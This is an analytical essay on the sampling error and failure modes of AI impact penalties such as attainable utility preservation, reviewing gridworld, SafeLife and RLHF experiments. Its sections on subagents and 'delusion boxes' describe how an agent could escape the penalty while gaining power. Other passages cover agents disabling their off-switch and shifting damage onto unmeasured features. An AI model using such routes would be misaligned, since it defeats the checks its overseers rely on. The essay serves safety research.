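Noise in the Q-values doesn't affect the penalty for doing nothing, because AUP subtracts that action's Q-value from itself and gets exactly zero. The noise adds a penalty of 0.08λ to every other action. With λ at 1 and ignoring discounting, a harmless 13-step route to a goal worth 1 accumulates a penalty of 1.04, so the agent does nothing instead. The added penalty also varies between actions. Q-values are noisier for actions the agent rarely tries, so AUP penalizes those actions more, whatever their effects.

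More training data for each goal reduces the bias. Four times as much data typically halves both the noise and the bias. In a small deterministic gridworld, a table of Q-values can converge to the exact values, which eliminates the bias. A neural network in a large environment rarely learns the exact values.

Subtracting 0.08 from every penalty would correct the penalties for harmless actions, but an action with a true change of 0.3 would then have a penalty of 0.22. A designer willing to penalize squared changes can do better by training two independent Q-functions for each goal and multiplying their estimates of the change. If the errors are independent and average zero, the product averages exactly Δ². This doubles the training, and squaring gives large changes to a few goals more weight than the original penalty does.

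### The best of several noisy actions

Estimates of POWER avoid the absolute value but have their own bias. Attainable utility depends on the best available action, and the highest of several noisy Q-values tends to be too high. This is the optimizer's curse again, but it now occurs within each sampled goal, so averaging over more goals does not remove it.

If five actions are equally good and their estimated values have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate is 0.116 too high on average. Q-learning uses that estimate in the target for the previous step's value, so the bias builds up. If all five actions are equally good in every state, the bias grows to 0.116/(1 − γ), or about 3.9 at a discount factor of 0.97. After normalization, this makes POWER about 0.12 too high, which is a larger change than the 0.083 of POWER the robot loses when room A is bricked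 up.

The bias is much smaller where one action is clearly best, because the noise then rarely changes which estimate is highest. It is largest in places like a locked room, where nothing the agent does makes a difference. As a result, if an action moves the agent from a place where its choices matter at every step to one where they don't, the estimated loss of power will be too small. A standard remedy, double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to estimate its value. This removes the upward bias but can produce a smaller downward one.

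### Exploring once for many goals

Reducing noise requires more experience, so the amount of experience a large auxiliary set needs matters. The reward-free exploration algorithm of Jin and colleagues explores once for any number of goals. For each state and time step, it sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and learns policies that collect this reward. It then runs a random mixture of those policies, estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded data, and solves the resulting model for each goal.

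The algorithm ignores states that no policy is likely to reach. With 20 states, 20-step episodes and a tolerance of 1 out of a possible 20, it ignores a state if every policy has less than a 1 in 16,000 chance of reaching it.

All these results concern the number of episodes of experience, not the number of auxiliary rewards. An agent that explores this thoroughly can find a near-optimal policy for any reward it receives, but an analyst still has to average over 738 rewards to meet Hoeffding's bound for POWER at one state.

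Covering every possible reward takes about $S$ times as many observations of each action as covering one known reward, where $S$ is the number of states. With one known reward, the agent only has to estimate the average value of the next state, which is a single number. To cover every reward, it has to estimate all $S$ next-state probabilities accurately enough to work for any reward.

A sampled auxiliary set doesn't need this much coverage. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that finds near-optimal policies for $N$ tasks with exploration that grows only as $\log N$, which roughly doubles between 30 goals and 738. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the logarithm in their setting, where the agent learns each reward function from samples. They prove a bound that doesn't depend on $N$ for known reward functions, and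 a designer who draws the auxiliary rewards does know them.

*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that bounds for every reward can be too conservative, since many applications involve at most a polynomial number of rewards, meaning no more than some fixed power of the numbers of states, actions and steps. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, have now pinned down the difference. Writing $A$ for the number of actions and $H$ for the number of steps in an episode, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm covers a class of polynomial size with

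$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{H^4S^2A}{\epsilon}$$

episodes. They also prove that covering every reward takes at least about $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$, which an earlier algorithm achieves. Here $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss in total reward per episode. When it is very small, the first term dominates and covering every reward costs about $S$ times as much as covering the smaller class. In a world with a million states, that is a factor of a million.

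These bounds guarantee less at ordinary accuracies. With 20 states and 20 steps, the second term is larger unless $\epsilon$ is below 1/400, on a scale that runs up to 20. When $\epsilon$ is above about 1/20, the whole bound for the smaller class exceeds the earlier algorithm's bound for every reward. Ridel and Cohen's result is still a large improvement. In the same world with five actions, the first term for the 2023 paper's algorithm dominates only if $\epsilon$ is below about $10^{-10}$.

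Such bounds can depend on the number of features instead of the number of states, but only under a strong assumption. In *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) cover every reward that is linear in $d$ features with about $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ episodes, however many states there are. Their theorem requires the transition probabilities to be linear in the same features, which rules out a compact description of the room with 1,000 switches. If an action takes every setting of the switches to a distinct new setting, the table of transition probabilities has full rank, so $d$ must be at least the number of states. Under the weaker assumption that only the optimal Q-values are linear in the features, they prove that exploration can take exponentially many episodes, even in a deterministic environment. In deterministic environments,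 a polynomial number of samples is enough if a simulator can start from any chosen state.

When attainable utility is estimated from the same data set for every goal, errors in the data can also affect many goals at once. If a sticky door opens more often in the data than it does in reality, the estimate will be too high for every goal that needs the door, and averaging over more goals will not remove the error.

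### Splitting a fixed training budget

If a designer trains separately for each of $k$ auxiliary rewards, each gets only $1/k$ of the available experience, and the noise in its Q-values grows as $\sqrt k$. Adding rewards then reduces the sampling error but increases the bias from this noise.

Suppose an action changes attainable utility by 1 for 4% of goals and has no effect on the rest, so the true average change is 0.04. Suppose also that the noise in the estimated difference would have a standard deviation of 0.02 if one goal received the whole budget.

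| Auxiliary rewards $k$ | Noise per goal | Bias | Sampling error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.034 | 0.085 | 0.092 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.076 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.084 | 0.035 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.021 | 0.15 |

The best number of rewards, $k$, is about 12 here. The squared error is roughly $b^2k + \sigma^2/k$, where $b$ is the bias with a single goal and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the change across goals. It is smallest at $k = \sigma/b$. Going from 12 rewards to 100 doubles the error. Even at the best $k$, the typical error is almost twice the true average of 0.04, so this designer needs more data before worrying about the number of goals. The error falls only as the fourth root of the budget, so running 16 times as many episodes halves it and raises the best $k$ to about 50.

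The trade-off is milder for changes in average power. Each goal's noise has $k$ times the variance, but averaging over $k$ goals divides it by $k$, so the noise in the average stays the same. Only the bias from taking the highest of several noisy action values grows with $k$.

Designers can avoid most of this by using the same experience to learn about every auxiliary reward, since Q-learning can update the values for all of them from any step the agent takes. But an agent that trains on one task may never visit the states that matter for the other rewards. Jin and colleagues note that a random walk can also take exponentially long to reach distant states.

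### Features that no auxiliary reward includes

An auxiliary reward can only measure changes in things that affect its value. Suppose every reward is a weighted sum of features, and the designer forgets to include the condition of the carpet. Every sampled reward then gives the carpet zero weight, so ruining it changes no auxiliary Q-value unless the damage also gets in the robot's way. A larger sample would stop an agent from exploiting changes in the included features that the draws had missed by chance, but no number of draws from this distribution will produce a reward that depends on the carpet.

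Leaving the carpet's condition out of the features can hide much of an action's effect. Suppose an action shifts the included features by a vector of length 3 and the carpet's condition by 4, so the combined shift has length 5, and the reward weights are standard normal. Over goals that include the carpet, the average absolute change is 0.80 × 5 = 4.0. Without the carpet, the estimate converges to 0.80 × 3 = 2.4 as more rewards are sampled. The penalty also gives the agent an incentive to shift damage to unmeasured features. If battery charge is an included feature and going around the carpet uses more of it, a robot with muddy wheels is penalized less for driving straight across.

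Checks based on the same reward distribution can't reveal the gap. Two halves of the sample will agree, and held-out rewards also give the carpet no weight. The designer has to change the distribution, which needn't require a larger sample because the number of rewards needed at one fixed state doesn't depend on the number of features.

Turner's gridworld experiments mostly avoided the problem by drawing random rewards over the full state of the environment. As he explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), nobody had to write a box or a vase into the penalty. This works when the state describes everything. If a robot's auxiliary rewards depend on camera images, it gets no penalty for damage outside the camera's view. If they depend on an encoder's output, it gets no penalty for changing details that the encoder drops.

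### What the penalty compares

Even exact Q-values for a perfect set of goals may measure the wrong thing. AUP compares each action with doing nothing for one step, which researchers call the stepwise inaction baseline. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a problem with this baseline that the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna had described. A robot opens a door on its way out, and the wind will now blow in and break a vase unless the robot closes the door. Compared with doing nothing, closing the door increases the robot's ability to pursue goals that involve the vase, so AUP penalizes it. More auxiliary rewards would give the designer a more precise estimate of that penalty, but the robot would still have a reason to leave the door open.

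The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to treat people's corrections of its actions as damage and undo them. Turner said he didn't know how to keep this benefit without the door problem. He added that in some environments the agent cannot do nothing. For example, an agent that can only move forward through a branching tree gives up options at every step.

Filan also asked why the penalty should measure the robot's abilities rather than its owner's, since the owner's loss is what matters when a robot breaks a vase. Turner replied that a robot's possible actions are much easier to write down than a person's. He added that if people can still correct the robot, its remaining ability to pursue their real goal limits how much they can have lost. He acknowledged that the two abilities can differ, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner. A thousand auxiliary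 rewards would measure the robot's abilities very accurately but would not reduce that difference.

### Devices that hold every auxiliary value still

A capable agent might also arrange its surroundings so that the penalty no longer reflects its power. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes an agent in a long corridor that has to press a button at the far end. At several points along the way, it could gain the ability to teleport. Its auxiliary reward is for reaching a spot it can reach only by teleporting, so the penalty discourages it from moving closer to those points. But the agent can build a second robot as a subagent without moving closer. The agent then does nothing for ever, which makes its penalty zero by definition, while the subagent learns to teleport and presses the button.

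An auxiliary Q-value generally describes an agent that drops its task and pursues the auxiliary goal, but the subagent can respond to what the agent actually does. If the agent ever starts to pursue an auxiliary goal, the subagent will help or hinder it just enough to keep the agent's attainable utility unchanged. The agent never starts, so this rule never limits the subagent in practice. In one version, the subagent promises to take the agent to the rewarded spot on request, then dismantles the agent. The auxiliary value stays the same because the agent could still make the request, even though it never does.

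Sampling more auxiliary rewards doesn't help, because a single rule can cover all of them. Cancelling side effects goal by goal gets harder as $k$ grows, but a subagent of this kind makes the change zero for every goal in the distribution. The true AUP penalty is therefore zero, and the sample estimates it exactly. Redrawing the goals or auditing with held-out ones doesn't help either.

The subagent could also be a "delusion box" instead of a robot. This is a device that holds all the agent's auxiliary values constant while the agent gains power, and Turner has conceded that an agent could use one to avoid a random-reward penalty. One such device would detect when the agent was pursuing an auxiliary goal and restrict the agent to its original level of success at that goal. Armstrong later wrote that the underlying problem is an agent's ability to place restrictions on its own future actions.

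These cases are constructed, and they work only if the agent plans with accurate values and can build the device without a large penalty along the way. Armstrong accepts that a large and varied auxiliary set makes the design harder, but he argues that a highly capable subagent could satisfy many conditions at once. Most subagents would probably affect some auxiliary values, but the argument only requires that the agent can find one that affects none.

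Measuring the penalty against a baseline in which the agent had never acted helps somewhat, because a subagent then has to keep the auxiliary values near their original levels for as long as it operates. Armstrong concluded that the subagent could still escape most of AUP's limits on power. In the comments on *Appendix*, Turner called the problem the main open challenge in impact measurement. He also suggested that a very rich class of rewards, such as every linear function of a camera's pixels, might behave differently from the cases Armstrong analysed.

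### Using the agent's own reward

Turner's proposed repair in 2020 did away with sampling. An agent gains power in order to do better at its own goal, he reasoned, so the penalty should measure its ability to pursue that goal. A device might hold some other auxiliary value still while the agent became more capable, but the agent can't become better at its own goal without becoming better at its own goal. His final version penalizes only increases:

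$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left\{\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)\right],\; 0\right\}}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $s_a$ is the state after taking the action and $s_\varnothing$ the state after doing nothing. The numerator leaves out the immediate reward, so the agent can earn reward without a penalty as long as its prospects don't improve. The denominator is the cost of waiting one step, which keeps the penalty from vanishing when the differences in value are small.

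In the corridor example, the optimal value for the robot's original goal is 7.5 in the corridor, 8 in room B and 2 in room A, and waiting a step loses 0.45. Entering B has a penalty of (0.5/0.45)λ, or about 1.11λ. Entering A has no penalty, although the robot can never get out. The robot enters B at once if λ is below about 4, as it would without a penalty, and stays in the corridor forever if λ is higher.

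Krakovna objected that such an agent would probably either do nothing or just optimize its reward, depending on λ. She also argued that the new penalty can't prevent side effects even in principle, whereas random rewards have a decent chance of covering the outcomes people care about. The agent's own reward usually isn't what people want, and if it were, nobody would need an impact penalty. In her example, an AI system designs new viruses in a laboratory. The penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, which would make it better at its job, but not from letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic.

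Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned the idea behind the formula. Turner had compared it to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could then repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours or switch to better steel. He couldn't see what it would mean to pursue a goal over time without becoming more able to achieve it, except to be short-sighted. He thought that random auxiliary rewards were a good proxy for power, failing only in very strange circumstances or under adversarial optimization, and that the new version gave up that advantage.

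There was little evidence against these objections. Turner had tested the new penalty in only one gridworld, where the agent can disable its off-switch. The agent disabled it only for λ up to 0.125, compared with 1 under the earlier penalty. Armstrong also argued that an agent could defeat the new penalty by building a subagent. The agent could program the subagent so that pausing construction for a turn gives the same expected reward as continuing, so no single step increases the agent's expected reward compared with doing nothing.

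Turner largely accepted the criticism of his equations, but still thought there might be a better way to express the idea. At the end of the series of posts in which he proposed it, he put the chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophes exists at 25%. For less capable agents, he gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects across a very wide range of real tasks.

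By the time of the AXRP interview, he had become less interested in using impact penalties to make highly capable AI safe. Even with a perfect measure, he said, each developer would choose how much impact to allow, and competition would push some of them to allow too much. A penalty also does not address inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its designers specified. In October 2024 he wrote that AI had developed differently than he had imagined, with systems that learn from language instead of by competing in simulated games, and that the uses he had suggested for AUP now seemed quaint.

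## Experiments with sampled rewards in gridworlds and SafeLife

The AUP experiments are relevant to sample size because Turner and his co-authors trained agents with different numbers of auxiliary rewards and measured their side effects and task reward. They did not compare the sampled penalty with its true average over the goal distribution, so their results concern how many rewards produce good behaviour, which can be far fewer than an accurate estimate needs.

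### Five random goals in a gridworld

*Conservative Agency* used five small levels, each with a task and one possible side effect. In Options, the quickest route to the goal pushes a crate permanently into a corner, while a longer route leaves it movable. In Damage, the agent can run into a person pacing across its path. In Correction, the agent can disable its off-switch. In Offset, the agent has to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and should not put it back afterwards. In Interference, the agent should leave a moving pallet alone. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, but it never observed the deduction. Completing the task without the side effect therefore scored 1, doing nothing scored 0, and completing the task with the side effect scored −1.

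Turner and colleagues drew new auxiliary rewards for every trial, 30 by default, each of which gave every state of the level a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The agent moved at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly followed its learned policy for another 2,000. Each step updated the Q-values for every auxiliary reward, so a larger set needed more computation but no extra experience.

With these settings, the agent got the best possible outcome in every level except Correction. It failed there because the penalty compared each action with doing nothing for a single step, not because the auxiliary set was too small. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so the penalty for disabling it now is small. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on. At their discount factor of 0.996, disabling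 the switch at once is worth 250 and waiting a step first is worth 249. The penalty is based on this difference of 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. A version that planned ahead, comparing the action with doing nothing over nine steps, passed all five levels.

Turner and colleagues report that the agent needed few sampled rewards ("merely *five* sufficed"), but they later narrowed this claim to the Options level, which needed about five. In the blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner adds that Options had significantly more states than the other levels (Correction had only about 19) and that its results got worse fastest as the sample shrank.

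Turner and colleagues inferred that attainable utilities are correlated across goals. Otherwise, a designer would have to sample an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

The result suggests that the crate matters to many goals. For five random goals to include an affected one 95% of the time, the side effect has to affect at least 45% of all goals. That is plausible in a small level. Suppose wedging the crate in the corner cuts the number of states the agent can reach from 20 to 10. With uniform random rewards, every state is equally likely to be the best one for a goal, so half of all goals lose their best state. Five random goals then include at least one of these 97% of the time.

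But this explanation relies on only one conspicuous change that removes a large share of a small world. We can infer little from it about changes that matter to fewer goals, which a sample of five can easily miss. The designers chose in advance a single side effect to score in each level, so an agent lost no points for causing any other lasting change.

The test also tolerated large errors in the estimated size of the penalty. The reward for finishing the level is 1 minus the weight λ, or 0.33 with λ set to 0.67. If the safe route takes two more steps, discounting at 0.996 per step reduces that reward by about 0.003. If we ignore any penalties for the extra moves, the safe route is better whenever the measured penalty for wedging the crate exceeds that loss. In the example with 20 states, the true weighted penalty is about 0.03, so the agent would still have taken the safe route with an estimate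 ten times too small.

Relative reachability, a rival method in the same experiments, used one auxiliary reward for every state in the level instead of a random sample. It also protected the crate and the person, but it failed Correction and Offset despite covering every state. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to the situation it used for comparison and to its penalizing only losses.

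Turner and colleagues averaged their learning curves over 50 trials. Each trial used a new random set, so repeated trials measure how often a set of a given size leads to good behaviour. Even if all 50 trials succeeded, the failure rate could still be up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. They could also have measured the estimation error itself with very little computation, by solving 738 reward functions in a level with 19 states. The average over those functions would have been a good standard for judging the smaller samples.

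### From dozens of states to billions

In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner considers whether the penalty works by preserving the agent's access to states. If it does, he argues, a world with a billion states would need many more than five auxiliary rewards, because each one would cover only a small part of it.

With random rewards, an action's effect on average attainable utility may also be too small to detect. Suppose an agent can quickly reach any of a billion states and an action cuts off half of them. The action cuts off the highest-reward state for half of all uniform random goals, so a handful of draws still includes some affected goals. But the best of the remaining half-billion rewards is almost as high as the best of the full billion, so average normalized attainable utility falls by only about one part in a billion. No learned Q-function is accurate enough to detect that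 change, and drawing more goals would not make it larger.

A related reason Turner gave for abandoning uniform rewards in large worlds is that learning their Q-functions would take far too much experience. For each random goal, the agent would have to find the best state, which could be any of the millions in a level.

SafeLife, the larger world, builds on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, and a small disturbance can spread. Turner and colleagues trained agents on four SafeLife tasks. Three, whose names begin with "append", reward the agent for building grey patterns in marked areas. The fourth, prune-still-easy, rewards it for removing red patterns. The levels also contain fragile green patterns, which the task reward ignores. The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they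 would have been if the agent had never acted. As a rule of thumb, disturbing one green pattern adds 4 to the score.

To get an auxiliary reward that a network could learn, Turner and colleagues first let the agent explore for 100,000 steps. They trained an encoder to compress each screen the agent saw to a single number, and used that number as the reward. A network then learned Q-values for this reward over a million steps. In the last 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its actual task under the AUP penalty, while the auxiliary network stayed fixed.

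The baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone for the same total of five million steps. Append-still got an extra million steps, and append-spawn had its own schedule. Turner and colleagues also tried a simpler auxiliary reward that needs no encoder. This reward, a random projection, multiplies each pixel of a shrunken screen by a random weight and adds up the results.

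| Task | Return with one encoder reward | Side effects, relative to PPO | Random projection instead of an encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-still-easy | Higher than PPO's | 28% | Lower return than the encoder version; as many side effects as DQN, another unpenalized learner |
| Prune-still-easy | About the same | About 75% | Same as PPO on both |
| Append-still | Lower | 63% | Slightly worse than the encoder version on both |
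| Append-spawn | 111% of PPO's | 39% | Same return as the encoder version; 52% of PPO's side effects |

(One sentence in the results section calls the random projection's performance on append-spawn extremely poor, but the figure of 52% and the paper's discussion both contradict it.)

One auxiliary reward was therefore enough to reduce side effects in all four tasks, in levels with billions of states. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for a wide range of goals, so almost any single goal is enough to detect the damage. When Turner described an early version of these results, he wrote that he knew of no theory that explained them.

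The reduction in side effects may not show that the penalty measured changes in attainable utility well. Turner and colleagues also trained an agent with a naive penalty on the number of cells that differ from the start of the level. That penalty uses no goals or Q-values, yet the agent left fewer side effects than AUP in prune-still-easy and append-still. In static levels, then, almost any penalty that discourages change protects the green patterns. Append-spawn is a more demanding test because new yellow cells keep appearing at random. The naive agent usually earned no reward there, while the AUP agent beat PPO on both measures. Even there, nobody checked whether the AUP agent had preserved its ability to pursue goals other than the one in its penalty.

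The auxiliary rewards were also more alike than random goals need to be. In the random projection, every pixel's weight lies between 0 and 1, so every reward rises when the screen gets brighter. Two long lists of independent weights from that range have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so any two of these rewards would have a correlation of about 0.75 if the pixels varied independently and equally. A small sample can represent such a goal distribution well, but part of the correlation comes from how the designers drew the goals. The experiment would have to include opposing goals to test the hypothesis about the world.

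### Eight networks for one goal

In a separate experiment on append-still-easy, Turner and colleagues tried auxiliary sets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 rewards, and encoders that compressed the screen to 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers (latent dimensions). For each setting, they trained agents with five random seeds on each of three randomly generated sets of levels and averaged the results over the last 100 episodes.

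The default setting used one reward from a one-number encoder and achieved 98% of PPO's return with just over half of PPO's side effects. Sets of 4 and 8 rewards did worse. This surprised Turner and colleagues, because in the gridworlds a larger set had reduced side effects without hurting task performance. They ended the paper by asking why one reward performs well and more than two perform poorly.

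However, this experiment cannot show how many goals to sample. Turner and colleagues used the one-number encoder for every set size, so the larger sets only added networks that learned the same goal. When they tested encoders with more outputs, which could have supplied different goals, they kept the set size at one.

It is then unclear why eight attempts at learning one goal did worse than one attempt. Competition for a fixed amount of training does not explain it, since each reward had its own million steps. Nor does a penalty that grows with the number of rewards, since the 2020 version of AUP averages the penalty over them.

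A third explanation is noise in the Q-values, which gives even harmless actions a penalty that averaging does not remove. With one network, the errors are small for some actions and large for others, so the agent can do its task through actions that happen to have low penalties. Suppose five harmless actions would serve the task equally well, and the noise in each estimated change is Gaussian with standard deviation τ. With one network, the lowest of the five penalties is 0.22τ on average. With eight independent networks, the averaged penalties are all close to 0.8τ, and the lowest is about 0.55τ. A larger set would then raise the penalty for acting, even though it estimated that penalty more consistently. This could reduce the agent's return, but it would not explain an increase in side effects.

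Turner and colleagues also thought the penalty might act as a shaping reward, an extra reward that happens to guide the agent towards its task. In append-still-easy, the AUP agent started learning its task 1.1 million steps late and still overtook PPO by step 2.8 million. If some of the benefit of a single reward came from such guidance, a more accurate average could guide the agent less. They did not test this hypothesis.

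Chance is another possible explanation. The default settings produced 28% of PPO's side effects on append-still-easy in the main comparison, but just over half on the same task in this experiment. The levels were different, and the results appear to be sensitive to which levels the generator produces. Comparisons between set sizes are more reliable than that gap suggests, because every size used the same three sets of levels. But with only three sets and five training seeds on each, chance could still have a large effect.

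For most numbers of training levels, the agent caused more side effects when the encoder had a larger latent dimension, meaning more outputs. Turner and colleagues found that auxiliary rewards built from more dimensions were harder to learn, which presumably made their Q-values less accurate. When every episode took place in a new level, however, an encoder with 16 outputs showed signs of reducing side effects significantly without reducing return. An early version of the SafeLife work had also used 16 outputs, with one random weighted sum of them as the reward.

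Using more diverse goals in SafeLife takes more training, since each new goal needs its own network and may be harder to learn than the encoder's single number. Eight rewards at a million steps each bring the total from 5 million steps to 12 million. At the same rate, the 738 rewards from Hoeffding's bound would take about 742 million. Turner and colleagues suggest reducing the number of steps with off-policy learning, which would let the agent learn all its auxiliary Q-values from the same experience, as the gridworld agent did with its tables.

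The policies were trained against a fixed sample, because the auxiliary network stayed the same for 3.9 million steps. This optimized them against the sample only weakly, since the agents learned only from their total reward and nobody searched for policies that kept the sampled penalty low while changing a great deal else. Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on their training levels and did not test them on held-out auxiliary rewards. A policy that exploited the one sampled goal would have shown up only if it also disturbed green cells.

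### Ten future tasks, drawn again at each step

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) used samples of a similar size for a related purpose, but drew them differently. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, they gave the agent a bonus for remaining able to do other tasks later. Each possible future task is to reach a particular state. The task is worth $\gamma^n$ if the best route takes $n$ steps, and nothing if the state is unreachable. The bonus is the average over all states, which the agent approximates with a sample of 10.

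In the published algorithm, the agent draws a new sample of these tasks at every step, so the sample size mostly affects how noisy the bonus is from step to step. The sample size of 10 is therefore not comparable with the five fixed rewards in *Conservative Agency*.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the bonus on a task with a vase in the agent's path, a crate puzzle like Options, and two versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing game, one with two boxes and one with three. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

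| Auxiliary reward | Vase | Crate | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact values | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned by a network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The second row effectively uses a single auxiliary goal, since returning to the starting state is one of the possible future tasks. This works for the vase, which the agent can walk around. In the other levels, the agent cannot finish its own task without doing something irreversible, such as collecting a coin. It then can't return to the starting state however carefully it behaves, so the auxiliary goal gives it no reason to avoid further damage. SafeLife's single reward did not have this weakness because it varied with the whole screen, so an agent could lose only part of its value. How well a single auxiliary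 reward works therefore depends on its type, and a goal that is either reachable or not needs to be combined with others.

Krakovna and colleagues also compared agents that learned from sampled tasks with value iteration using exact values, which comes close to testing the sampling itself. For each auxiliary reward, the agent and value iteration arrived at the same policy. This is evidence that 10 redrawn tasks were enough to find the right policy in these levels. The comparison doesn't measure how far any single estimate of the bonus was from the full average, and it covers only worlds small enough to solve exactly.

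Some side effects returned when a neural network replaced the exact values. The network version caused 12% of the unpenalized agent's side effects in the vase level and 35% in the level with three boxes. It also used 10 goals per update, drawn from a changing store of 100 states the agent had visited. Some of the difference may come from goals that never entered the store or from the lower discount factor (0.95 instead of 0.99), so the comparison doesn't isolate errors in the network. But it shows, as SafeLife did, that the quality of the learned values can matter more than the number of goals.

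In a fifth level, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt, and a person at the end eats it if the agent does nothing. An agent with the plain bonus took the dish off the belt in every episode because many future tasks involve the dish. Sampling more tasks would not fix this error, since it occurred even with exact values. The agent stopped taking the dish when Krakovna and colleagues gave it credit only for tasks that would also have remained possible if it had done nothing.

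For each kind of agent, they tried eight bonus weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest that still let the agent do its task or, in the network version, earn at least 90% of the task reward. Turner and colleagues likewise tuned their SafeLife settings on one task before using them on all four. This kind of tuning hides errors of scale. If a small sample or a poor network halved every penalty, doubling the weight would restore the behaviour exactly, and the error in the estimate would not show in the results.

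### Differences on a map of POWER

Gladstone AI's POWERplay experiments report the POWER estimates themselves. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, used a 31-cell maze with two agents, one representing a human and the other an AI system. Each agent can be in any cell, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. Each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, and the two agents' goals are unrelated.

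Estimating POWER takes more computation here than with one agent, because each sampled pair of reward functions requires solving two decision problems over the whole maze. The procedure first finds the best policy for the human while the AI moves at random. It then freezes that policy and finds the AI's best response to it. Each agent's POWER is its normalized value under these two policies, averaged over the sampled pairs of reward functions.

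Harris and simonsdsuo interpret small differences in POWER between states. In one case, the human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI stands in a corridor next to the human and 0.653 when the AI stands at a junction, where the AI has more options. When they forbid the agents from sharing a cell, the order reverses, with 0.640 for the first state and 0.651 for the second. They report no sample size or margin of error for these values.

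A rough calculation shows how many draws such comparisons need. Both agents are short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.1, so POWER depends mostly on the best reward within one step. Suppose the value for a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.2, close to that of the three-option corridor. The two states probably lead to different joint states with independent rewards, so using the same draws for both would hardly help. By the rule of two standard errors, it then takes about 440 draws to detect a difference of 0.027 and about 2,600 to detect a difference of 0.011. A few hundred draws would comfortably support the broad contrast between junctions and dead ends, but the second comparison could easily come out wrong.

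The patterns in the maps give some reason to trust the estimates. Similar places in the maze have similar POWER values, and when the two agents can't share a cell, cells next to the other agent have consistently lower POWER than comparable cells further away. For a short-sighted agent, sampling error would tend to break up such patterns, because the rewards of different joint states are independent. So a pattern that recurs in dozens of cells deserves more confidence than a difference between two cells.

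The correlations between the two agents' POWER are harder to judge. For short-sighted agents, the correlation across all joint states is −0.54 when they can share a cell and −0.45 when they can't. For far-sighted agents, it is −0.32 when they can share a cell and −0.45 when they can't. Sampling errors that are independent between the two agents would bring each correlation closer to zero, especially where true POWER varies less from state to state. Some of the differences could therefore reflect different amounts of noise in the maps. Harris and simonsdsuo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation.

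Comparing maps from separate draws is fairly easy because Gladstone AI released POWERplay with code for reproducing every figure in the series. Harris and simonsdsuo also propose trying other goal distributions, because real-world rewards are sparser than uniform ones and often follow power laws. A sample size that gives stable maps with uniform rewards could be far too small for heavy-tailed rewards.

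## Experiments from other uses of sampled or learned rewards

The agents in these experiments optimized only weakly against their auxiliary rewards, and nobody tested them on rewards held out from training. Researchers in other areas have come closer to testing strong optimization and held-out rewards. Some have optimized language models hard against a few imperfect measures of quality and measured how actual quality changed. Others have trained agents on a finite set of goals and tested them on new ones.

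### Optimizing against five reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a learned reward. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a network, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. After enough training, the score often keeps rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. To reduce it, developers can combine the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, hoping that a response that scores well because of one model's errors will score badly with the others.

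Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five small reward models trained on the same preference labels with different random seeds. A much larger "gold" reward model provided the labels in place of people, and its score counted as the true one. In their main experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They combined the five models' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score (worst-case aggregation), or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

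In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest combined score. Coste and colleagues tested this with noisy labels and $n$ up to 12,500. The true score eventually fell when they used the mean, but not with either of the cautious rules. Ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. They also tested PPO, which changes the language model itself. The cautious rules reduced overoptimization under PPO, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times larger, and performance was worse.

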